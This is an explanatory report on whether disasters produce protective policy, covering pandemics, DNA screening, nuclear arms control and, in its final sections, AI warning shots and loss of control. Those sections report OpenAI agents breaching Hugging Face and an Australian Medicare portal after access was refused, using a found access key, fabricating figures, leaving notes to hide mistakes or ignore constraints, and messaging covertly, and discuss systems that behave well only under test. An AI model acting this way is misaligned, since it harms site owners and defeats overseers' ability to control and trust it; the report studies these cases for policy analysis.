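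COVID-19 led to the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025. It is not yet in force, and countries can't sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing viruses and the vaccines made from them, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations on Pathogen Access and Benefit*. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that rich countries want companies to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, but that developing countries could then hand over a virus with no guarantee of getting the resulting vaccine. In November 2026, the negotiators said again that they would finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

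| Outbreak | Deaths | Main result | Time from the start of the outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2002–2003 | 774 | Revised International Health Regulations | Under 3 years |
| MERS in South Korea, 2015 | Nearly 40 | Faster approval of tests, more isolation rooms | About a year |
| Ebola, 2014–2016 | Over 11,000 | CEPI | About 3 years |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | About 15 million by the end of 2021 | Pandemic Agreement | Over 5 years, and not yet in force |

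The deadliest outbreak has taken the longest to produce its main international result, while the one that killed the fewest people led a country to change its laws within a year. The number of governments that had to agree explains this difference in speed better than the number of deaths does.

Spending has risen after each scare and then fallen or stalled. After someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people, the US federal government greatly increased its spending on biodefence. But the budget of one programme, which prepares hospitals for emergencies, fell from $515 million in 2004 to about $276 million in 2020. In 2019, donors spent about $374 million on helping poorer countries prepare for pandemics, less than 1% of all health aid. After COVID-19, they offered sums that were large by the standards of 2019 but well short of what organisations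 said they needed. WHO and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year from abroad, and donors set up a Pandemic Fund with about $2 billion to spend over several years. CEPI asked for $3.5 billion in 2022 and received pledges of about $1.5 billion at its main fundraising conference.

### South Korea's tests in early 2020

In May 2015 a 68-year-old man who had returned to South Korea from the Middle East fell ill. He visited several clinics and hospitals over ten days before a doctor in Seoul learned about his trip and asked for a MERS test, according to *Factors Influencing the Response to Infectious Diseases*. By then he had infected other patients, some of whom moved to other hospitals and infected more. In all, 186 people caught MERS.

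At first, only South Korea's national disease control agency could test for the disease. Officials added 17 regional laboratories on 30 May, five commercial ones on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June, according to *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*. But laboratories were still catching up with demand for tests after the number of new patients had begun to fall.

The South Korean government's 2016 review found that tracing, isolation and quarantine had ended the outbreak. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* explains that these measures work only if doctors know quickly who is infected. South Korea therefore created a procedure for approving new tests in an emergency. It also built more isolation rooms and required the government to tell the public where infected people had been, which it had been slow to do in 2015. In December 2019, the disease control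 agency held an exercise in which a family came home from China with a mysterious pneumonia.

South Korea confirmed its first case of COVID-19 on 20 January 2020. A week later, officials met test manufacturers and promised quick approval, and hospitals were using the first approved kit by about 7 February. *Public Health Emergency and Crisis Management* reports that the country could run more than 15,000 tests a day before the end of February. Laboratories later increased this to over 20,000, using samples from 633 sites, some of them drive-through clinics.

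In South Korea, commercial laboratories joined the testing about two weeks after the first confirmed case in both the 2015 MERS outbreak and the 2020 COVID-19 outbreak. But scientists had known about MERS since 2012, and South Korea still had no approved commercial test for it when the first patient arrived. In 2020, South Korean hospitals had an approved test less than four weeks after Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome on about 11 January.

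The United States found its first case at almost the same time as South Korea. Its disease control agency sent out test kits with a faulty component, and regulators did not let other laboratories use their own tests until 29 February. By then South Korea had tested about 90,000 people, and the United States a few thousand at most. Congress had passed a law on emergency approval in 2004, mainly with biological attacks in mind. South Korea passed its law in response to an outbreak in which people died because testing was slow, and its officials had rehearsed using it.

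*Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* credits MERS with making the rapid development of test kits possible. South Korea's experience is the best evidence that one outbreak can prepare a country for a larger one, because each step is on record: a failure, an analysis of what went wrong, a new law, a rehearsal and then a faster response. After a large cluster of cases in Daegu, South Korea cut new infections from about 900 a day at the end of February to fewer than 100 by mid-March, without a national lockdown.

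It is harder to estimate how many lives South Korea's experience with MERS saved. By the end of 2020, COVID-19 had killed about 18 of every million people in South Korea and more than 1,000 of every million in the United States, but only about 27 of every million in Japan, which had no MERS outbreak and tested far less. Masks may have mattered as much as tests, and *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* reports that South Koreans also bought masks in growing numbers after 2015. *COVID-19 in South Korea* reports that many experts considered the country's preparations insufficient because the government had not built the specialised hospitals it needed or made the disease control agency independent.

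MERS and COVID-19 were also unusually similar. Both are coronavirus diseases that cause pneumonia, and laboratories can detect both with the same kind of test. A society that had learned from MERS would be less prepared for a disease that spread widely before anyone felt ill, or for one that scientists did not know how to test for.

### Would the same measures stop an engineered pandemic?

Natural diseases have never killed everyone, and a virus that kills its hosts quickly has fewer chances to spread. A pathogen designed to do as much harm as possible might not have that limit. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 30 from an engineered pandemic and about 1 in 10,000 from a natural one.

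Some protection works whatever the origin of the disease. How well it works depends on R, the average number of people whom each patient infects when nobody is immune. If protective measures prevent a share s of infections, the outbreak shrinks only if

R(1 − s) < 1, or s > 1 − 1/R

A disease with an R of 1.5, roughly that of seasonal influenza, dies out if measures prevent a third of infections. At an R of 3, about that of the first strain of COVID-19, they have to prevent two-thirds, and at 10 they have to prevent 90%. If better ventilation and air filters prevented half of all infections, they would stop influenza but not COVID-19. They would still gain a lot of time, because after ten rounds of infection one case of COVID-19 would lead to about 58 new cases instead of 59,000 (1.5¹⁰ instead of 3¹⁰).

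| Measure | Natural outbreak | Engineered outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for known diseases | Find them early | May miss a new pathogen |
| Sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater | Finds known and new diseases | Can find a pathogen nobody has seen before |
| Vaccine platforms | Shorten the wait for a vaccine | Also shorten it, if the pathogen is one a vaccine can stop |
| Clean indoor air | Slows diseases that spread through the air | Slows them too, but may not stop them |
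| Screening DNA orders | No effect | Makes a pathogen harder to build |
| Limits on dangerous research | No effect, unless a laboratory studies the disease | Make accidents and misuse less likely |

A *vaccine platform* is a method that researchers can adapt to a new disease by changing the genetic instructions it carries. COVID-19, the largest outbreak in a century, improved this technology and showed that two platforms, the Oxford method and messenger RNA (mRNA), worked at a huge scale. But it also weakened support for them. Many Americans turned against the platforms, and in August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, including some for influenza strains that could cause a pandemic. The outbreak similarly led some states to restrict their governors' emergency powers.

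Efforts to clean indoor air have met less opposition but received little money. In 2023 the American society of ventilation engineers published its first standard for controlling airborne infections in buildings. The standard is voluntary unless a local building code requires it. Cleaner air would also reduce colds, influenza and the effects of wildfire smoke, which are the kind of additional benefits Baum looks for.

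### Controls on synthetic DNA and dangerous research

The last two measures in the table would not have stopped SARS, MERS or Ebola, so natural outbreaks give people little reason to ask for them. In *synthesis screening*, companies that make DNA to order for researchers check who the customer is and whether the order matches a dangerous pathogen. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the concern behind screening to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemicals. Nobody fell ill, but companies developed screening software on their own, and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010.

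The US government first made DNA screening a condition of federal research funding in 2024. An executive order in May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace that rule. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the replacement, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026, 15 months after that deadline. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit organisation that also works on biological threats.) Researchers with federal money will have to buy from certified suppliers, whose screening software the National Institute of Standards and Technology will test. Suppliers must report suspicious orders, and laboratory machines that make DNA must not run any job that the software has not approved. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

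The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it doesn't apply to private buyers, so a supplier that serves only them can avoid the cost of screening. A later president can also withdraw the policy, as happened to the 2024 rule. Both houses of Congress are considering bills that would cover the whole American market. Large DNA manufacturers support a law because companies that already screen have to compete with some that don't. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also support one, and signed an open letter described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

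Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes support for screening to both parties' concern about national security, the industry's wish for common rules, and biosecurity incidents. She adds that Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on similar measures, and that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to sell there. Most of this came from argument and a laboratory demonstration, as Wiener would recommend. Getting from the poliovirus experiment to a rule with serious penalties took 24 years.

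COVID-19 had more influence on rules for dangerous research, because many Americans suspect that the virus came from a laboratory. Other people think the evidence points to animals. On 28 July 2026 the US government released a policy on dangerous *gain-of-function* research, which gives a pathogen new abilities such as spreading more easily. According to NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the policy is the first explicit prohibition on such research. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the policy is based on what the research could lead to, whereas earlier rules covered a limited list of pathogens.

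*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that the US government will not fund seven kinds of experiment and that an independent board will review any project that might qualify. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the wording is so vague that officials could apply it too loosely or too strictly. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall believes the policy will discourage infectious disease research in general. The government had already suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Like the rule on synthetic DNA, the policy depends on federal funding, so privately funded laboratories can continue such work.

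If COVID-19 came from animals, Americans may have reduced the risk of an engineered pandemic because they blamed the wrong cause for a natural one. In that case, the third of the seven conditions, that people blame the right cause, is less strict than it seemed. But a rule based on a disputed story is easy to attack and is a poor guide for officials judging which experiments are dangerous.

The same policy bans funding for *mirror life*, microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules, which nobody has yet made. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to create such microbes, warned that people, animals and plants might have no defence against them. As at Asilomar, experts acted early, when few people had anything to lose.

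### Castle Bravo and the Cuban missile crisis

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, but the yield was 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in the lithium fuel. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, well outside the declared danger zone. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and one died that September. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons, and within weeks of the test the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for an end to testing.

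The fallout then reached people who lived far from any test site. Scientists found radioactive strontium in milk and children's teeth. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began to negotiate a ban in 1958 and stopped testing while they talked, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States soon followed.

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. For 13 days the two governments came close to war, and they had no fast way to talk. The United States took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who later broadcast his replies on the radio to save time. In June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. People had suggested such a link before the crisis, but neither government had treated it as urgent.

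In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could not agree on banning underground tests, which were hard to distinguish from earthquakes. The Soviet Union offered up to three inspections a year on its territory, but the United States wanted seven. Tests in the open air needed no inspections, because other countries could detect the debris from outside.

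Both precedents therefore helped produce the treaty. Fallout had created public demand for it and kept negotiators working for years, and the crisis made Kennedy and Khrushchev want an agreement enough to accept a partial one. The treaty sharply reduced new fallout. But the three governments moved their tests underground, and more than two-thirds of all nuclear tests took place after 1963. The number of warheads in the world roughly doubled, to about 70,000 in 1986. Like filters on Chinese coal plants, the treaty was an easier remedy that reduced the harm people had noticed but left the larger danger in place.

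The hotline did address the danger of war. It lowers the chance that a crisis turns into a catastrophe (c in Cotton-Barratt's product), but it doesn't help survivors if that happens. American and Soviet leaders used it in 1967 to explain their fleets' movements during a war in the Middle East.

### False alarms that stayed secret

Several events that may have been as dangerous did not frighten the public. In January 1961 an American bomber broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps needed to explode, and a government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented an explosion. The public did not see his report until 2013. During the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine under pressure from American ships reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo that American officials did not know he had.

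In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the report was a mistake, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles. The satellites had probably detected sunlight reflected from clouds. The public learned about the incident in the 1990s.

These events led Soviet engineers to work on the satellite software and American engineers to make bombs less likely to explode by accident. But no government changed how many weapons it had or how quickly it could launch them, and voters could not demand such changes because they had not heard about the danger. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Officials also hid this accident, blaming infected meat until 1992, so it could not serve as a warning to other countries with dangerous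 laboratories.

Visible accidents had more effect. In January 1968, two years after a similar crash in Spain, an American bomber with four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland and scattered plutonium over the ice. Within days the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock.

False alarms change little, partly because of secrecy and partly because people can take a near miss as proof that the safeguards work. When American computers wrongly reported a Soviet attack in 1979 and again in 1980, the press found out, and Congress investigated. The Air Force replaced faulty equipment and built a separate site for testing software, but the United States and the Soviet Union both kept their missiles ready to launch. The comparison leaves out any alarms that are still secret.

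### What remains of arms control in late 2026

The largest cuts came after 1985, when President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In 1987 they agreed to eliminate a class of missiles, and a 1991 treaty reduced long-range weapons. Frightening events contributed. Reagan learned that Soviet officials had feared a 1983 NATO exercise might be cover for a real attack, and Gorbachev said the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident had shown him what even a small nuclear war would do. But the Soviet Union was also short of money and wanted better relations with the West, so it is hard to tell how much fear contributed.

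New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump declined President Putin's offer to keep to its limits while they negotiated a new treaty. *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, points out that for the first time since the 1970s, the two countries have neither a treaty limiting their arsenals nor talks about one. The American government wants any new agreement to include China. China, which has more than 600 warheads, has long argued that the United States and Russia, with more than 5,000 each, should make deep cuts first.

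Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They repeated the 1985 statement and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks, but set out no steps to limit weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi also proposed a way for the three countries to communicate in a crisis, Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

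The agreements that survive mostly help to prevent a war by mistake. The United States and Russia still warn each other before they launch certain missiles, and a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents remains in force. Both countries run centres that exchange messages day and night. On 11 September 2001 the American centre used this link to assure Russia that the United States was not preparing to attack it. *From declaration to feasibility*, from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, notes that China has far fewer such agreements with Russia and hardly any with the United States. This may be partly because China has never been through anything like the Cuban missile crisis with the United States.

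### Who felt the danger, and who could act

Warnings worked best when the people who felt the danger could act on it. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both spent days expecting a war that they might have to start, and between them they controlled nearly all of the world's nuclear weapons. The officials who had failed to contain MERS worked for the government that could change the law on tests. The people most at risk from Ebola lived in countries that could not afford to develop a vaccine, so they had to wait until richer countries were frightened too.

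South Korea could also act alone, and it got most of the benefit of its own tests. The hotline needed two governments and the test ban needed three, but none had to trust the others much. The Pandemic Agreement needs the consent of countries with opposing interests, and a cut in nuclear weapons now depends on three rivals who would have to inspect one another. Synthetic DNA falls in between, because the United States can set rules for its own market, but a customer turned away by an American supplier may find a supplier abroad.

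Attention faded after each of these events. According to the historian Paul Boyer, 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1964, the year after the test ban. South Korea was lucky that COVID-19 came less than five years after MERS, while many of the same officials and doctors were still at work. An engineered pandemic might not follow a natural one so soon.

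As with flood insurance, fading attention does less damage when nobody has to renew the protection. The test ban has no end date, and neither does South Korea's law on emergency tests. New START had an end date, and it lapsed when the two presidents failed to agree on a replacement.

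## Artificial intelligence: do incidents lead to protection against loss of control?

Outbreaks and nuclear crises usually come years apart, but by mid-October 2026, the AI company OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its systems misbehaved, most of them from May or June. Most involved *agents*, which carry out long tasks by themselves, for example by writing programs and using websites.

The larger threat is *loss of control*, in which an AI system pursues goals disastrous for people and is too capable for anyone to correct or switch off. A *warning shot* is a harmful but survivable event that makes people take a larger threat of the same kind more seriously. AI safety researchers have long disagreed about whether warning shots would precede a loss of control and whether anyone would act on them.

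### The case for learning from weaker systems

Around 2019, the research group AI Impacts interviewed four researchers who expected people to prevent loss of control over AI without much special effort. According to Alignment Newsletter's summary, they thought AI would probably improve gradually, so a problem would show up in a weak system before a stronger one could make it fatal. They expected developers to then fix it, since nobody wants to build a system that works against its owner.

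Rohin Shah, who wrote the summaries and was one of the four, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe at about 10%, even without extra work by longtermists. His optimism depends heavily on gradual progress. If AI improved in a sudden jump, he put the chance at 70%, though with much less confidence.

The researchers also said what would change their minds. Paul Christiano would worry more if a system attempted a *treacherous turn* and failed. In a treacherous turn, a system behaves well while it is weak, then turns on people once it expects to win. Adam Gleave would worry more if developers were racing each other, or if there were better evidence that systems develop goals of their own. The economist Robin Hanson thought that most work should wait until the problem was clearer, and that too many early predictions of doom would teach people to ignore later ones.

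Incidents could also make new laws possible. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that governments find it hard to justify acting on an abstract danger, so measures such as a pause in development may be open to discussion only after something has gone wrong. Advocates can then ask politicians to respond to a failure everyone has seen instead of a forecast. This is an example of Kingdon's policy window, so advocates need to have a proposal ready.

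### What an incident would have to achieve

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of AI more capable than humans, suggested using COVID-19 to test the hope that AI incidents will lead to protection. The pandemic had killed millions of people, yet governments had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though such a ban would require giving up far less than a halt to advanced AI. The United States has since banned federal funding for some of this research, which weakens his example, but the ban came more than six years after the pandemic began.

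Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *the myth of ai warning shots as cavalry* that an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it calculates that this would reduce suffering and costs. Hospitals would first blame a power cut or a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the cause, much of the public would have lost interest. Campaigners who hope a warning shot will persuade people would therefore still have to persuade them beforehand.

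A comment on Elmore's post quotes the writer Gwern, who expects early failures to look clumsy or even adorable, like a small child threatening to kill someone. Such a near miss can alarm people, or they can conclude that nothing bad happened and take more risks. Dillon and Tinsley found the second response in their hurricane experiments.

Other sceptics have set out what a successful warning shot requires. It has to happen early enough for people to respond, and it must be sudden, shocking and unexpected, or people will get used to the danger. They have to blame AI for it, and they have to want AI development to slow down as a result. Finally, a workable response has to be available. The most discussed candidates each fall short somewhere:

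| Incident | Why it might work | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic that someone started with AI's help | Sudden and frightening | Nobody may be able to prove that AI helped, and people may want more AI to develop treatments |
| AI that helps commanders choose targets | Shows what AI can do in war | Secret and gradual, and armies that benefit will want more of it |
| Armed robots used against crowds | Shocking to watch | People may blame the police or the robot's maker |
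| A cyberattack on power or water | Disrupts daily life, and AI's part may be easy to detect | People may get used to attacks or buy more AI for defence |

Past cyberattacks suggest that disruption at home draws more attention than technical skill. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. The company shut its pipeline, drivers queued for petrol and the White House became involved. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people outside cybersecurity remember it.

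These requirements are strict because the sceptics want a response strong enough to stop companies from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If a warning shot had to convince half of the people who doubted the danger, COVID-19 would probably not count as one for pandemics. A smaller incident could still produce a more modest response, such as a duty to report accidents.

### Would fixes for weak systems work on strong ones?

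Shah thinks the disagreement is probably mainly about whether developers will solve the underlying problems or apply quick fixes that stop working as systems improve. Researchers at Soares's institute expect the problem to be so hard that trial and error will produce solutions that only appear to work.

A developer that catches an agent cheating can retrain and retest it. This works because the agent can't stop the developer. A system that could copy itself elsewhere or disable its monitoring might have to be safe before it first had the chance to do so. A system that understood it was being tested could also behave well only during tests, so developers would learn little from its good results about what it would do later.

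Correcting visible failures can even remove the evidence of hidden ones. Suppose a company tests 1,000 versions of a system, of which 900 are honest, 90 cheat openly and 10 cheat but hide it. If the company discards the 90 it catches, the share that cheat falls from 10% to about 1.1% (10 out of 910). But its test now finds no cheating, because it can't detect the 10 cheats that remain.

Optimists answer that developers can improve the test as well. They can read a system's reasoning, study its internal workings or use other AI systems to check it. Shah expects that systems somewhat more capable than people will still think in concepts people understand, and that developers can use those systems to help oversee even stronger ones. If each generation is only slightly better than the last, a method that works on one will probably work fairly well on the next. This approach could fail if a new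 system can evade every check, because developers may not notice until it is too late to go back.

### When a warning speeds up a race

Even a developer that understands a warning may not slow down if it fears a rival. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual task a person can. The first to deploy it wins a prize worth V and pays a cost I. The system is safe with probability π. If it isn't, both rivals suffer a loss D. When the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

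deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

let the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a developer compares them. Each developer prefers to deploy first once V exceeds I/π, however large D is. A developer without a rival would also count that loss, and would wait until V exceeded (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

With I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100, a developer with a rival will deploy once the prize is worth 12.5, but deployment is only worth the risk once the prize is worth 37.5. Between these thresholds, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", both rivals race even though they expect to lose by deploying. If a warning shot convinces both that a catastrophe would be twice as bad, the second threshold rises to 62.5 but the first stays at 12.5, so they race as hard as before and have a worse expected result.

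The effect is worse if each developer thinks its own system is safer. Suppose each believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75% chance. Each now wants to deploy first even when the prize is worth only 6.25, because it believes it is protecting the world from the other. If D doubles, the prize needed falls to zero, so a warning would speed up the race.

But a warning may also change how likely people think a catastrophe is. If an accident leads both rivals to lower their estimate of π from 80% to 40%, they will wait until the prize is worth 25 instead of 12.5. A company whose own agents have just broken into someone's computers also has less reason to think it is the safer rival. Tan's conclusion holds for a warning that makes catastrophe seem worse, but not for one that makes it seem more likely for both rivals.

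The model also assumes that waiting does not make anyone safer, because the rival will deploy at the same risk. Shah assumed the opposite in his interview. He thought racing slightly faster would bring a little more power but raise the risk of extinction, which would be a bad trade for everyone. He would worry more if a small lead could decide who controlled the future, as it does in the model.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Slower progress in the United States would therefore slow China too, and the United States could probably keep its lead. American companies often say that China would take the lead if they slowed down. If governments and companies believed the United States could keep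 its lead, they would find it easier to respond to a warning.

Tan thinks a warning shot can help if it persuades governments to change the payoffs. They could require a developer to deposit money in advance and forfeit it if it deploys a system without an independent safety certificate, so the penalty would not depend on anyone surviving to collect it. Full protection would require a deposit of 2D, which nobody could afford if D were the cost of global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still help. Alternatively, the winner could agree to share the prize. In the example above, guaranteeing the loser 40% of it would remove the reason to deploy too early.

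### Safety measures that postpone a failure

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue that preventing small failures could itself be harmful. They assume that every AI system will eventually fail, that a more powerful system will do more damage when it does, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail. Under these assumptions, safety measures make the eventual disaster worse, just as good equipment harms a climber who is certain to fall by letting them get higher first.

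Suppose that without safety measures a system fails early and does 10 units of harm. With them, it might never fail, but if it does, it will fail later, when it is powerful enough to do 1,000 units. The measures then reduce expected harm only if they bring the chance of failure below 1%. If the system is certain to fail even with the measures, they multiply the harm by 100.

Monitoring AI agents could have a result similar to the levee effect. If it stops agents from breaking into websites, it could remove the incidents that make people cautious, and companies might then give more powerful agents more access.

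Failure may not be certain. Safety research could produce systems that never fail catastrophically, or it could limit the damage from failures. Cappelen and colleagues doubt both, partly because fallible people have to design the safety measures. But their argument depends mainly on the assumption that failure is inevitable, which they don't establish. Even if they are right, a company doesn't have to let accidents happen in order to learn. It can publish the attempts that its monitoring stopped, as airlines share near misses.

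Cappelen and Hawthorne take a wider view in *AI Survival Stories*, written with Simon Goldstein. They describe four ways in which humanity could survive:

- Technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- People ban the research that would make it so.
- Powerful systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that do.

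Accidents matter most for the second story, since a serious one could persuade governments to agree on a ban. The accident would have to be large enough to overcome the companies' interest in continuing, yet leave governments able to act. People would also have to blame AI in general, because if they blamed only one careless company, its competitors would offer a safer product.

A ban would then have to last. With a 1% chance of breaking down each year, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century (0.99¹⁰⁰). But a ban that eventually broke down could still help, because researchers could use the time to make the third or fourth story more likely. Accidents can also help them do this by showing how systems fail.

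### What OpenAI's agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to solve a test question, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that the agents had also hacked OpenAI itself, and that the attack on Hugging Face turned out to be much larger than first reported.

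OpenAI did not always volunteer this kind of information. In the spring, its agents had taken over a disused German wiki. The company knew about the takeover but chose not to disclose it because it did not consider it a security incident. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The public could not respond to these incidents while they were hidden, just as it could not respond to the nuclear false alarms that governments kept secret.

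In September the company published six more cases and a new procedure for reporting them, under which any employee can ask for an investigation. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes several:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions to ignore its normal constraints into the summaries it used to continue its own work. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
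- During training, copies of a model called GPT-5.6 Sol left themselves instructions to hide mistakes from users, for example by inventing missing data.
- Asked about earnings in a Californian county, a model found someone's access key online and used it without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up.
- Models that were supposed to be working separately used a software repository to leave each other messages.

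The optimists predicted some of this. AI systems deceived people and were willing to get around restrictions while people could still correct them, and OpenAI found several of the cases itself. None was clearly a treacherous turn of the kind Christiano had in mind, because the systems' behaviour seems to have been aimed at finishing tasks or hiding poor work rather than gaining lasting power. OpenAI also warns that individual cases do not show how common such behaviour is.

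It is less clear whether developers are fixing the problems fast enough. In the same statement, OpenAI said the industry had not solved alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. The company published four more cases in October. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. If a new generation of models arrives every few months, developers may be studying one generation's failures while they train the next.

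### Australia after the Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when an Australian government website refused it access to some information. The site publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent got around the block and reached files that were not public. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems had not detected the breach.

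This incident was a weak candidate for a warning shot because it hurt nobody and ministers called its impact minor. But it was sudden, and OpenAI's admission left no doubt that an AI agent was responsible. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese could explain it in a sentence, by saying the agent had not accepted "no" for an answer.

The government's response was much larger than the harm. Australia's National AI Plan had earlier dropped a proposal for mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. The plan created an AI Safety Institute with A$30 million but no legal powers. On 10 November, less than seven weeks after telling the public about the breach, the government announced that it would set up a regulator that could impose significant penalties.

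Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties. Companies with the most advanced models would have to:

- keep their systems secure during development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation
- report incidents quickly
- publish their safety plans
- follow updated standards

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the breach. One was to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*).

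None of this is law yet. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* says the government wanted to introduce a bill by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027. The assistant minister responsible for technology, Andrew Charlton, said the breach had confirmed the government's existing priorities. Ministers have an obvious reason to say this, but if it is true, the breach sped up a policy they already wanted. Less than two weeks before the breach became public, the chief executives of the largest AI companies had called for slower development, which could also have changed ministers' minds.

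Aviation might offer lessons for the proposals. A parliamentary committee's final report recommended barring regulators from using certain information from mandatory reports to impose penalties, though they could still investigate independently. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that the committee also wants evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees. This would address a weakness of incident reports, which can only include what a company notices and chooses to mention.

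Geography limits Australia's influence. American companies train their most advanced models in the United States and can use them internally for months before offering them to customers. An Australian regulator could keep a dangerous product out of the country, but that would not protect Australians from a system that escaped control in California. The committee suggests that companies training models abroad could meet the requirements through a network of national AI safety institutes, but this arrangement would depend on other governments.

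### Separating break-ins from loss of control

Most of the American response also dealt with the kind of harm that had just occurred. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that in late September President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies met officials on 3 December to agree on dates. They will hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum controls in place by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) says the controls are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways".

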